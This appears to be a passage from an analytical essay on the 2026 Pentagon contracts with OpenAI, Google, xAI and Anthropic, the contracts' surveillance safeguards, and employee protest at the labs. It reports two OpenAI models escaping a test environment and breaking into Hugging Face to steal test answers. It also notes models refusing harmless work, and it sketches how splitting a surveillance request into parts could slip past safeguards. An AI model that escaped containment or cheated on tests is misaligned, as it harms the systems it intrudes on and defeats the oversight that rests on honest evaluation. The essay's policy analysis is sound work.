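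The amendment of 2 March added a real prohibition on surveillance but did not change the weapons clause. OpenAI published no contract language to support its statement that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies were excluded.

It is also unclear how much discretion OpenAI has over its safeguards. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", and Tillipman asked which term would prevail if a safeguard blocked a lawful use. On 4 March, two days after the amendment, OpenAI's national security policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". A section of the contract called "System Oversight" might settle Tillipman's question, but the government blacked it out entirely. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks, which may contain one.

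### An example with purchased data

Suppose a Pentagon office buys phone location records covering an American city, and an analyst asks a model to list everyone who attended several protests, with their home addresses. Fortune (2026) reported that the legality of such large-scale analysis is unclear, so assume the Pentagon's lawyers have approved it.

Under OpenAI's original contract, the analyst could probably go ahead. The contract barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". The Pentagon could argue that records on sale to anyone are not private, and that monitoring under its own procedures is not unconstrained.

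The amended contract should bar the analyst's search for protesters, because it covers "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" and the search is plainly deliberate. A search for a foreign agent's contacts would be harder to judge. If the model profiled thousands of Americans along the way, the Pentagon could say it had not surveilled them "intentionally". Lawyers and employees raised this problem with the Financial Times soon after the amendment. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, raised a separate problem. He thought "tracking" and "monitoring" might require persistence over time, in which case a single query about who had visited a mosque and booked a trip would be neither.

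OpenAI's safeguards might catch the protest request because the analyst states its purpose. They would be less effective if the analyst split up the job, first asking which devices appeared at a set of coordinates on certain dates, then using other software to match the devices to addresses.

Under Google's contract, the analyst would be doing something both parties agreed "should not" happen, unless the Pentagon considered its oversight appropriate. If Gemini refused, the Pentagon could ask Google to adjust the filter. xAI accepted the same "all lawful" clause, and its contract has no other publicly known limit. A contractor using Llama under Meta's exception would face no published restriction on the request, and Meta could not see it.

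Anthropic's proposed terms addressed the case most directly. Amodei wrote in the memo that, near the end of the talks, the Pentagon offered to accept those terms if Anthropic deleted the phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". He called this the single line that exactly matched the scenario the company feared most, and found the request "very suspicious". His memo gives only one side of the negotiation, but an Anthropic spokesperson had told Fortune (2026) before the deadline that the Pentagon's compromise language came with "legalese" that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will".

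The phrase was also clearer than "mass surveillance." Lawfare criticized Anthropic's red line because "mass surveillance" is not a term of art in American surveillance law, so the two sides could easily disagree about what it covered. "Analysis of bulk acquired data" describes something the analyst either did or did not do. Even so, Anthropic could not have seen the analyst's request and would have depended on the Pentagon's lawyers or a whistleblower to apply the ban.

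### The "minimal refusal rates" papers

The dispute over the phrase "minimal refusal rates" is about technical safeguards. The Intercept found the phrase in a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003. OpenAI replied that it had rejected the wording and that the signed version did not contain it.

The outlet had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the papers it received were marked as drafts. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released papers and the executed contract.

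Both accounts agree that the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse, since OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the language. The request may have had a legitimate purpose. Models sometimes refuse harmless work, such as summarizing a manual on bomb disposal, and Anthropic advertised that its government models "refuse less" with classified material. But a target for the overall refusal rate doesn't separate mistaken refusals from those that protect a red line, so employees who were reassured by ChatGPT's refusals would need to know which ones OpenAI had agreed to keep.

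### Did OpenAI add limits to placate its staff?

Amodei wrote in his memo that OpenAI signed and Anthropic did not because "they cared about placating employees, and we actually cared about preventing abuses". The quotation appears in NDTV's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Slams Sam Altman For 'Straight-Up Lies' In Pentagon Deal*, which took it from TechCrunch. The Decoder's extracts include another line about placating employees, but it concerns Palantir, which had offered both labs a system that would supposedly block certain uses. Amodei thought Palantir had wrongly assumed that Anthropic needed something to calm unhappy staff.

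Amodei apologized on 5 March for the memo's tone. He said he had written it within hours of the announcements of 27 February, that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", and that it was out of date. He did not say which of its claims he withdrew. By his own dating, he wrote it before the amendment, so he can't have been judging the stronger surveillance language. He had also called OpenAI's employees "sort of a gullible bunch" in the memo, and Nolan (2026) used the word "gullible" in the headline, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*. Many of those employees had signed letters supporting Anthropic.

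OpenAI is not publicly known to have answered the charge about placating employees. In its published defense of the deal, it argues nearly the opposite, that other labs had removed safeguards from their models and relied on usage policies, while OpenAI kept its safeguards and could check compliance. OpenAI has a point. Its wording is weaker than Anthropic's was, but Anthropic could not read what military users typed, and OpenAI can see more of what happens if its description of the deployment is accurate.

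Amodei's memo is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, because he was a competitor guessing at them on a very bad day. His guess had some basis, since OpenAI's leaders had spent months considering how staff would take the GenAI.mil deployment. If OpenAI did add limits to placate its employees, the employees won those limits, though several of them publicly questioned whether the wording was any good.

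The amendment, which addressed the gap on purchased data within three days of the deal, is the best evidence that staff won something. OpenAI was also losing customers at the time, so staff can't take all the credit.

Google is the strongest case against the idea that protest produces limits. More than 600 Google employees had signed the April letter by the day of the deal, while fewer than 100 OpenAI employees signed the letter supporting Anthropic's red lines. Yet Google's signatories got only a non-binding sentence. It names the two uses that the earlier petition to Jeff Dean singled out, so Google may have included it partly for its staff. If so, it fits Amodei's description of a placating gesture much better than OpenAI's amendment does.

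xAI took the "all lawful" clause too, and so did Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon got its central term from every supplier that signed, however its employees felt. Any influence staff had was over the language around that clause.

Timing probably explains part of the difference between OpenAI and Google. OpenAI negotiated its amendment days after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, when officials had reason to show that a deal with limits was possible. Google signed two months later, when the Pentagon already had other suppliers. OpenAI had also published some of its terms, which gave critics specific words to attack. Google published none of its terms, and its employees learned the wording from the press after the company signed.

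Anthropic's leaders drew its red lines, and no public evidence shows that staff demanded them. Employees may still have made the lines harder to give up. During the dispute, Reuters reported that Amodei could not be seen to capitulate "without alienating a core group of employees and consumers" who admired his stance. The report drew on people close to the company's investors, some of whom wanted a settlement and were frustrated with him.

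### What Turner asked for instead

Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who later resigned, had drafted much more detailed terms before Google signed. He has since published a version any company could use, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026). It proposes two standards and a system for checking them.

Under the first standard, a person must exercise real control over each decision to use force. Approving targets faster than anyone could evaluate them does not count as control. Systems that shoot down incoming weapons are exempt. The second standard bars the use of AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who are not already under individual investigation. It explicitly covers purchased data, and requires a judge's approval before anyone uses the AI to analyze an individual in the United States. The analyst with the protest records could not proceed, even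 if the Pentagon's lawyers approved. The standard also protects foreigners abroad, though less strongly, while the petition to Dean sought no protection for them.

Turner tied these standards to where the model runs. Work that might fall under either standard would have to stay on systems the company can monitor, and the company would have to be able to suspend service within 72 hours of finding good reason to suspect a violation. On networks cut off from the company, customers could have only models built for particular tasks, such as translation, with their other abilities removed as far as possible. Turner would have let the company adjust a model's refusals for legitimate military needs, much as Google agreed to do, but only if the monitoring stayed in place.

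A seven-person body, with at least four members from AI research, would review the contracts but could not block a deal. An annual report to all AI employees would give the number of times executives overrode the body's finding that a contract broke the standards. If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", the company would ask to see the legal memos showing why the intended uses were lawful.

The Pentagon would very likely have rejected those terms, since it had just broken with Anthropic over two much shorter ones. Turner expected objections and included some provisions that Google could trade away. But the internal half of the proposal did not need the Pentagon's consent, so Google could have set up the review body and the annual report even after accepting the Pentagon's contract.

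The review body would have influenced executives mostly by embarrassing them, so any who didn't mind a bad number in an internal report could have ignored it. It would also have depended on the chief scientist to appoint good members. Turner wanted Dean for that role, but Dean left in August. The draft provides for such a departure by passing the chief scientist's powers to the body's chair.

The most useful provision for ordinary employees is probably the right to ask whether their project complies. The body would have ten business days to answer. If it replied that executives had overridden an adverse finding, the company could not require the employee to keep working on the project as a condition of employment.

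## Whether protest was smaller than in 2018, and why

As a share of Google's whole workforce, the 2026 protests were at most about a tenth the size of the 2018 Maven protest. Among the people who build Google's AI, protest may have been about as common as it was across the company in 2018. The usual explanations for a quieter workforce therefore have to account for why DeepMind staff joined the dispute while most other Google employees stayed out of it.

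### Signatures as a share of staff

The Maven letter had nearly 4,000 signatures by May 2018, according to Gizmodo. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 85,050 employees at the end of March, so about 4.7 percent had signed.

Alphabet's workforce had grown to 194,668 by 31 March 2026 (Alphabet, 2026). The letter of 27 April against classified work had about 600 signatures when AFP reported it, or 0.3 percent of that workforce. A week later it had around 1,000, or 0.5 percent. The organizers would have needed about 9,200 signatures to match the 2018 rate.

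OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tetley (2026). By 28 February, 93 OpenAI employees had signed "We Will Not Be Divided", the joint letter supporting Anthropic's red lines, by Mr Branding's count. That is 2.1 percent of staff, about seven times the share of Google employees who signed the same letter, but less than half the share of Google employees who signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven.

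These figures all count signatories as a share of the whole company. That made more sense in 2018, when the signatories objected to what Google as a company was doing, than it does for the April 2026 letter. SiliconANGLE reported that most of that letter's signatories worked with Google's AI systems, while Alphabet's headcount also includes advertising salespeople, data-center technicians and many others who may have known little about the deal.

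Woo (2025), in *Google DeepMind*, put the lab's staff at 5,600 in September 2025. If all 1,000 signatories had worked there, 17.9 percent of DeepMind would have signed. The true share was lower, because staff in Google's cloud business and other divisions also signed, and nobody has published the split. But DeepMind would have needed only about 263 of the signatures to match the 4.7 percent who signed in 2018.

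The petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, gives a better estimate because its organizers circulated it among AI staff. Alex Turner, who wrote the petition, says in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that it drew about 250 signatures in a day or two. He describes the signatories once as staff of DeepMind and Google's research division and once as DeepMind employees. If all of them worked at DeepMind, they made up 4.5 percent of its staff.

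| Protest | Signatures | Staff counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven letter, May 2018 | 4,000 | 85,050 (Alphabet) | 4.7% |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", OpenAI signatories, 28 February 2026 | 93 | 4,500 (OpenAI) | 2.1% |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", Google signatories, 28 February 2026 | 573 | 194,668 (Alphabet) | 0.3% |
| Petition to Dean, about 27 February 2026 | 250 | 5,600 (DeepMind) | 4.5% at most |
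| Letter against classified work, 27 April 2026 | 600 | 194,668 (Alphabet) | 0.3% |
| The same letter, a week later | 1,000 | 194,668 (Alphabet) | 0.5% |
| The same letter, if all signatories worked at DeepMind | 1,000 | 5,600 (DeepMind) | 17.9% at most |

DeepMind's headcount is uncertain. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* gives 4,013 for March 2026, which would raise the share for the Dean petition to 6.2 percent. The comparison with 2018 is also imperfect, because nobody has published how many of the Maven signatories worked on AI. If AI staff signed at a higher rate than their colleagues in 2018, protest among AI staff may have fallen too.

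The timing of the counts also makes the 2018 protest look larger in comparison. Many employees heard of Maven in late February 2018, so the May count reflects more than two months of discussion, while the last known count for the April 2026 letter comes from its first week. More people probably signed later, but another 8,000 seems very unlikely.

Protest at Google shrank across the company as a whole but probably not much at DeepMind, where about 5 percent of staff also signed the May 2024 letter. Protest at OpenAI and Meta in 2024 and 2025 was clearly smaller than in 2018. No letter against military work is known to have come from either company's staff in those two years.

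### Beliefs about defense

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the rivalry with China may have persuaded some employees that democracies need better weapons. If so, fewer would probably object to the Pentagon as a customer, though some might still object to particular uses. The change would probably last as long as the threats do.

The Maven signatories had rejected defense work altogether, but much of the protest in early 2026 was compatible with some of it. Someone who wanted to arm Ukraine could sign "We Will Not Be Divided", and both Turner and Caitlin Kalinowski, who resigned from OpenAI, found some defense work acceptable.

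The Google employees' letter of April 2026 fits much less well with the idea that the threat from China won most objectors over to defense work. It opposed all classified work, and within a week more Google employees had signed it than are known to have signed the narrower joint letter. Some signers, like Turner, wanted less than the letter demanded. But if most objectors had been won over, the organizers would probably have struggled to find so many signers.

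Other events pushed opinion the opposite way. According to Steinhorn, the union drive at DeepMind in London grew largely out of concern about the Israeli military's use of the lab's technology in Gaza. One organizer told her they had joined because AI was helping authoritarian governments, including, in their view, the current US government. Turner's campaign began over immigration enforcement. Such employees could agree that democracies should be well armed and still not want to arm this administration.

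There is little direct evidence of what most staff believe. A survey of American AI professionals, published in 2020 by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects, and more willing when a project had a humanitarian purpose. The respondents worked across the industry, and no comparable survey of the four frontier labs' employees is publicly known.

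The survey came out before the invasion of Ukraine, so it can't show what the war changed. It suggests that many people in the field accepted defense work soon after Maven, even though the protest had been taken as evidence that they opposed it. This is consistent with the number of signatures, since more than 95 percent of Alphabet's employees had not signed the Maven letter. A small fall in the number of committed objectors could make a protest look much weaker, even if the average employee's views changed little.

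### Who works at the labs

Many of the people at these companies joined after 2018. Anthropic did not exist then. Alphabet added 109,618 jobs between the two headcounts, so at least 56 percent of its 2026 employees joined after March 2018. Woo reported that DeepMind grew from 2,500 people to 5,600 in two years, though some of the added staff may have moved from other parts of Google.

OpenAI's staff signed the joint letter of February 2026 at a much higher rate than Google's did. This is evidence against one explanation for smaller protests, which is that many of the newer employees joined to build advanced AI and may care about that more than about who buys it. If that were the reason, there should have been less protest at labs founded to build advanced AI than at an older company with many kinds of business. Within Google, too, much of the protest came from DeepMind, the part of the company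 whose mission is most like those labs' missions.

Recent hires such as Kalinowski and DeepMind's Sofia Liguori also left. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that people working on a general-purpose technology had not necessarily expected to work for a defense contractor. They might feel more betrayed than someone whose employer had always sold to the military.

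Recruitment may have affected which dangers employees worry about. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that staff in the United States were more concerned about AI's risk to humanity than about contracts with "war departments". The same person said that Anthropic's employees were unusually devoted to Dario Amodei and his mission, but that even there some were becoming more open to organizing. This is one outsider's impression of other companies, but it is consistent with the lack of any staff letter at Anthropic over Claude's first defense contracts, and with Evan Hubinger's wish to keep government misuse separate from catastrophic risk.

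#### Generals, secretaries and reserve officers

Several labs have also brought in people from the military and intelligence agencies, or sent their own executives to serve in them. OpenAI put the former intelligence chief Paul Nakasone on its board in June 2024. A year later the Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve lieutenant colonels: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, and Bob McGrew, who had led research at OpenAI.

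In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, the former Army secretary, as "senior counselor for national security modernization" to advise its government and business partners. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, quotes Gwanhoo Lee of American University, who considers the appointment part of a continuing effort to win government business by hiring senior officials. Driscoll had reportedly clashed with Pete Hegseth over promotions and how far to modernize the Pentagon, so his hiring does not show that OpenAI shares Hegseth's views.

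These appointments are better evidence of where the companies are going than of why their staff were quiet. A few senior people can't noticeably change the share of 4,500 employees who sign a letter. They might discourage dissent by showing ambitious employees that executives admire military service. But OpenAI made several of its national security hires in 2024, and its employees protested more in 2026 than in 2024. Driscoll arrived eight months after the dispute over the classified deal.

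### What employees could expect to win

Employees also have less reason to protest if they expect to lose or to suffer for it. Protest should therefore fall after a company punishes protesters or closes the places where they organize, and fall most among employees the company can easily replace.

The Maven protesters had some reason for confidence. Gizmodo noted in 2018 that Google's staff and users had successfully challenged a ban on sexually explicit posts on Blogger, the company's blogging service, in 2015. By 2026, the recent precedents were much less encouraging for protesters.

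#### The Nimbus dismissals

In April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google offices against Project Nimbus, an Israeli contract that Transformer values at $1.2 billion. Transformer reports that Google fired more than two dozen people, while the campaigners say it fired 50. The two figures probably cover different rounds of dismissals.

The dismissals involved a tiny fraction of Google's staff, but everyone else could see what had happened. Protest continued at DeepMind, where nearly 200 people signed a letter weeks later, but the dismissals may have led people to choose safer methods. The 2026 campaigners at Google mostly used letters, petitions and private messages, and let signatories stay anonymous. Some people presumably still did not sign because they feared retaliation, and signature counts leave them out.

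The lifelong non-disparagement clause in DeepMind's contracts may also have kept some people quiet. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that Google would ease the terms for new hires after staff challenged them. Liguori told Steinhorn that, from her own research, no other frontier lab has such a restrictive clause. If she is right, the clause can't explain why staff at other labs were quieter, since DeepMind had the harshest terms and some of the most outspoken employees.

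#### Closed forums

Laura Nolan said that Google learned from Maven to control internal communication. By her account, it shut down many mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. She left Google over Maven, so she was presumably not there for all of these changes.

Turner's experience supports her, since he gathered signatures for the petition to Dean by writing to colleagues privately. This can work within a lab of a few thousand people who know one another, but it is a very slow way to reach employees elsewhere in Google, such as engineers who work on Google Maps.

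This explanation best fits the numbers, since participation fell steeply across Google but held up among AI staff. It fits OpenAI less well. Several dozen people there could discuss military work on Slack in 2024, yet they produced no known letter. AI staff also had a more direct reason to care in 2026, because the Pentagon was buying the models they had built, and that alone might account for some of the pattern.

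#### Layoffs, automation and pay

Laura Nolan also thinks that layoffs have weakened employees, and that companies want to spend the money on AI that they believe might replace engineers. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan much the same about automation. Anthropic argued in research published in June 2026 that Claude was writing the large majority of the code merged into its codebase (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). If a model can do most of an engineer's work, a company has less to fear when the engineer threatens to leave.

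The headcounts only partly support this explanation. Alphabet had nearly 9,000 more employees in March 2026 than a year earlier, and OpenAI was planning to grow from about 4,500 people to 8,000 by the end of the year. But a growing company can still lay people off, and a single round of cuts can frighten thousands who keep their jobs. DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, according to Steinhorn. That may help explain why its staff protested more than the rest of Google. Meta fits the explanation poorly, since its staff revolted over other matters soon after large job cuts.

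Some DeepMind employees, however, told Steinhorn that automation was a reason to unionize now, before companies can claim that researchers are replaceable too. Liguori argued that the labs could not withstand a strike because Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance, though she did not think one was close. A recognized union would also make staff less dependent on executives' goodwill. If the London organizers get their ballot, the law will require the company to respect the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

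Steinhorn attributes low union membership in the tech industry partly to good salaries and stock options. She cites US government figures showing that 3.7 percent of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to unions, against 10 percent in other industries. An employee whose stock vests over several years loses a great deal by quitting early, but normally loses nothing by signing a letter. Equity should therefore reduce resignations more than signatures. It may also make some resignations easier, because employees whose stock has already made them rich can afford to leave.

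#### Other companies ready to take the work

A company has less reason to give in to its staff when the Pentagon can buy from a competitor, and by May 2026 several of Google's competitors had accepted similar terms. But Google also had willing competitors in 2018, and it still gave up Maven.

The business risk of refusing had grown more than the number of competitors. In 2018 Google gave up one contract and could still bid for others, while Anthropic's refusal in 2026 put far more of its business at risk. Even executives who sympathized with the protesters therefore had a much stronger reason to reject their demands.

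### A few researchers or many signatures

Turner thought a few hard-to-replace researchers mattered more to Google than a hundred ordinary engineers. He first thought he might need ten of them, then that Dean alone might be enough. Dean had been Google's thirtieth employee, and Turner thought losing him could leave the Gemini project "in shambles".

The job market supports his premise. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the labs offer elite researchers pay on the scale of professional athletes, and equity that can make early employees billionaires. Researchers move between rivals so quickly that a threat to leave is easy to believe. Pichai's efforts in August to keep Dean also support the premise.

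Still, nobody is known to have tested the strategy. Turner believes Dean could have stopped the Pentagon deal, but it is unclear whether Dean ever threatened to leave over it. Turner also noted that a chief scientist can't constantly get his way by threatening to quit. Star researchers have to save the threat for the issue that matters most to them, which for many may be computing power or control over their research.

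Protest by large numbers of employees also had some effect. Google dropped Maven after thousands of employees objected, and some Pentagon officials still held that against the company eight years later. Turner combined the two approaches. He organized the petition so that Dean would know colleagues supported him, since an executive who speaks for 250 colleagues is harder to dismiss than one who speaks only for himself.

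If Turner is right about who matters, the participation rate is a poor measure of a protest's power. Ten signatures from the people who lead a lab's training runs could worry its chief executive more than 1,000 signatures from across the company. The directors and vice presidents who signed the April letter did not stop the contract, but nobody has said whether any of them was as hard to replace as Dean.

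### Fear of the administration

Turner thinks that fear of the Trump administration partly explains why so many prominent people in AI did nothing. At the Paris conference in February where he asked Stuart Russell for help, the audience voted almost unanimously, by show of hands, for a statement defending Anthropic's right to do business. The association running the conference never issued one. Its members evidently agreed with Anthropic, so disagreement can't explain the silence. Turner says the interim director gave changing reasons, including that Anthropic had already said it would not give in.

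Fear would affect companies as well. Turner sent Google's lawyers several memos urging them to support Anthropic in court, arguing that the government could otherwise threaten Google in the same way in every future negotiation. Google stayed out of the case. Microsoft, which also sells a great deal to the government, filed a brief, so a large contractor could decide to take the risk.

Fear explains the behavior of executives much better than that of ordinary employees. An executive's public statements could bring retaliation against the whole company, while a research engineer who signs anonymously runs a much smaller risk. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed the joint letter just when the government began punishing Anthropic, when fear should have reduced protest. Fear also can't explain why employees at OpenAI and Meta were so quiet in 2024, under a different president.

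### Secrecy about the contracts

Secrecy may have held protest down, since people can't protest against a contract they haven't heard of. If so, there should be more protest where a company discloses its terms, and the number of objectors should rise when news of a contract gets out. Both happened in 2026. OpenAI published parts of its contract, and its researchers criticized particular phrases within days. Google announced nothing to its staff, and the April letter kept gaining signatures after the press revealed the deal.

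The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Beatrice Nolan suspected that Google hoped people had "moved on" after the backlash against OpenAI and would accept such deals as normal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told her it was disappointing that Google's terms had provoked less debate than OpenAI's, even though Google's looked weaker on the available evidence.

However, secrecy alone does not distinguish 2026 from 2018. Google had been working on Maven for about five months before many employees found out, and thousands then signed in protest. In 2018 they could spread the news through company-wide mailing lists, some of which Google has since closed. Secrecy probably hurts a protest more when staff have no easy way to share what they learn.

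It also doesn't explain why staff protested little in 2024 and 2025, when Meta's exception for Llama, OpenAI's partnership with Anduril and Google's new principles were all public. The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026 gave staff more to oppose than those announcements had, and protest grew within days.

### The July 2026 statement on slowing AI

Three months after Google signed its classified deal, AI workers organized on a larger scale over a different issue. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan reported that more than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development if that became necessary. They were particularly concerned that AI systems might start designing their successors faster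 than people could understand or control them.

The statement came after two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, said many of the signatories were worried about how the technology was advancing but did not want a pause.

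The signatories came from all four frontier labs, including Meta, where staff had been quiet about military work. This somewhat supports the view that lab employees care more about losing control of AI than about who uses it. It also shows that layoffs, equity and closed forums do not stop people from signing in large numbers, even across rival companies.

But signing this statement was much safer than signing a letter against a Pentagon contract. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The statement did not ask any company to slow down or give up revenue. Experts told Nolan that no lab could credibly slow down alone without losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the signatories turned to the government. Employees who feared the same problem with military contracts had instead asked their own executives to refuse the contracts.
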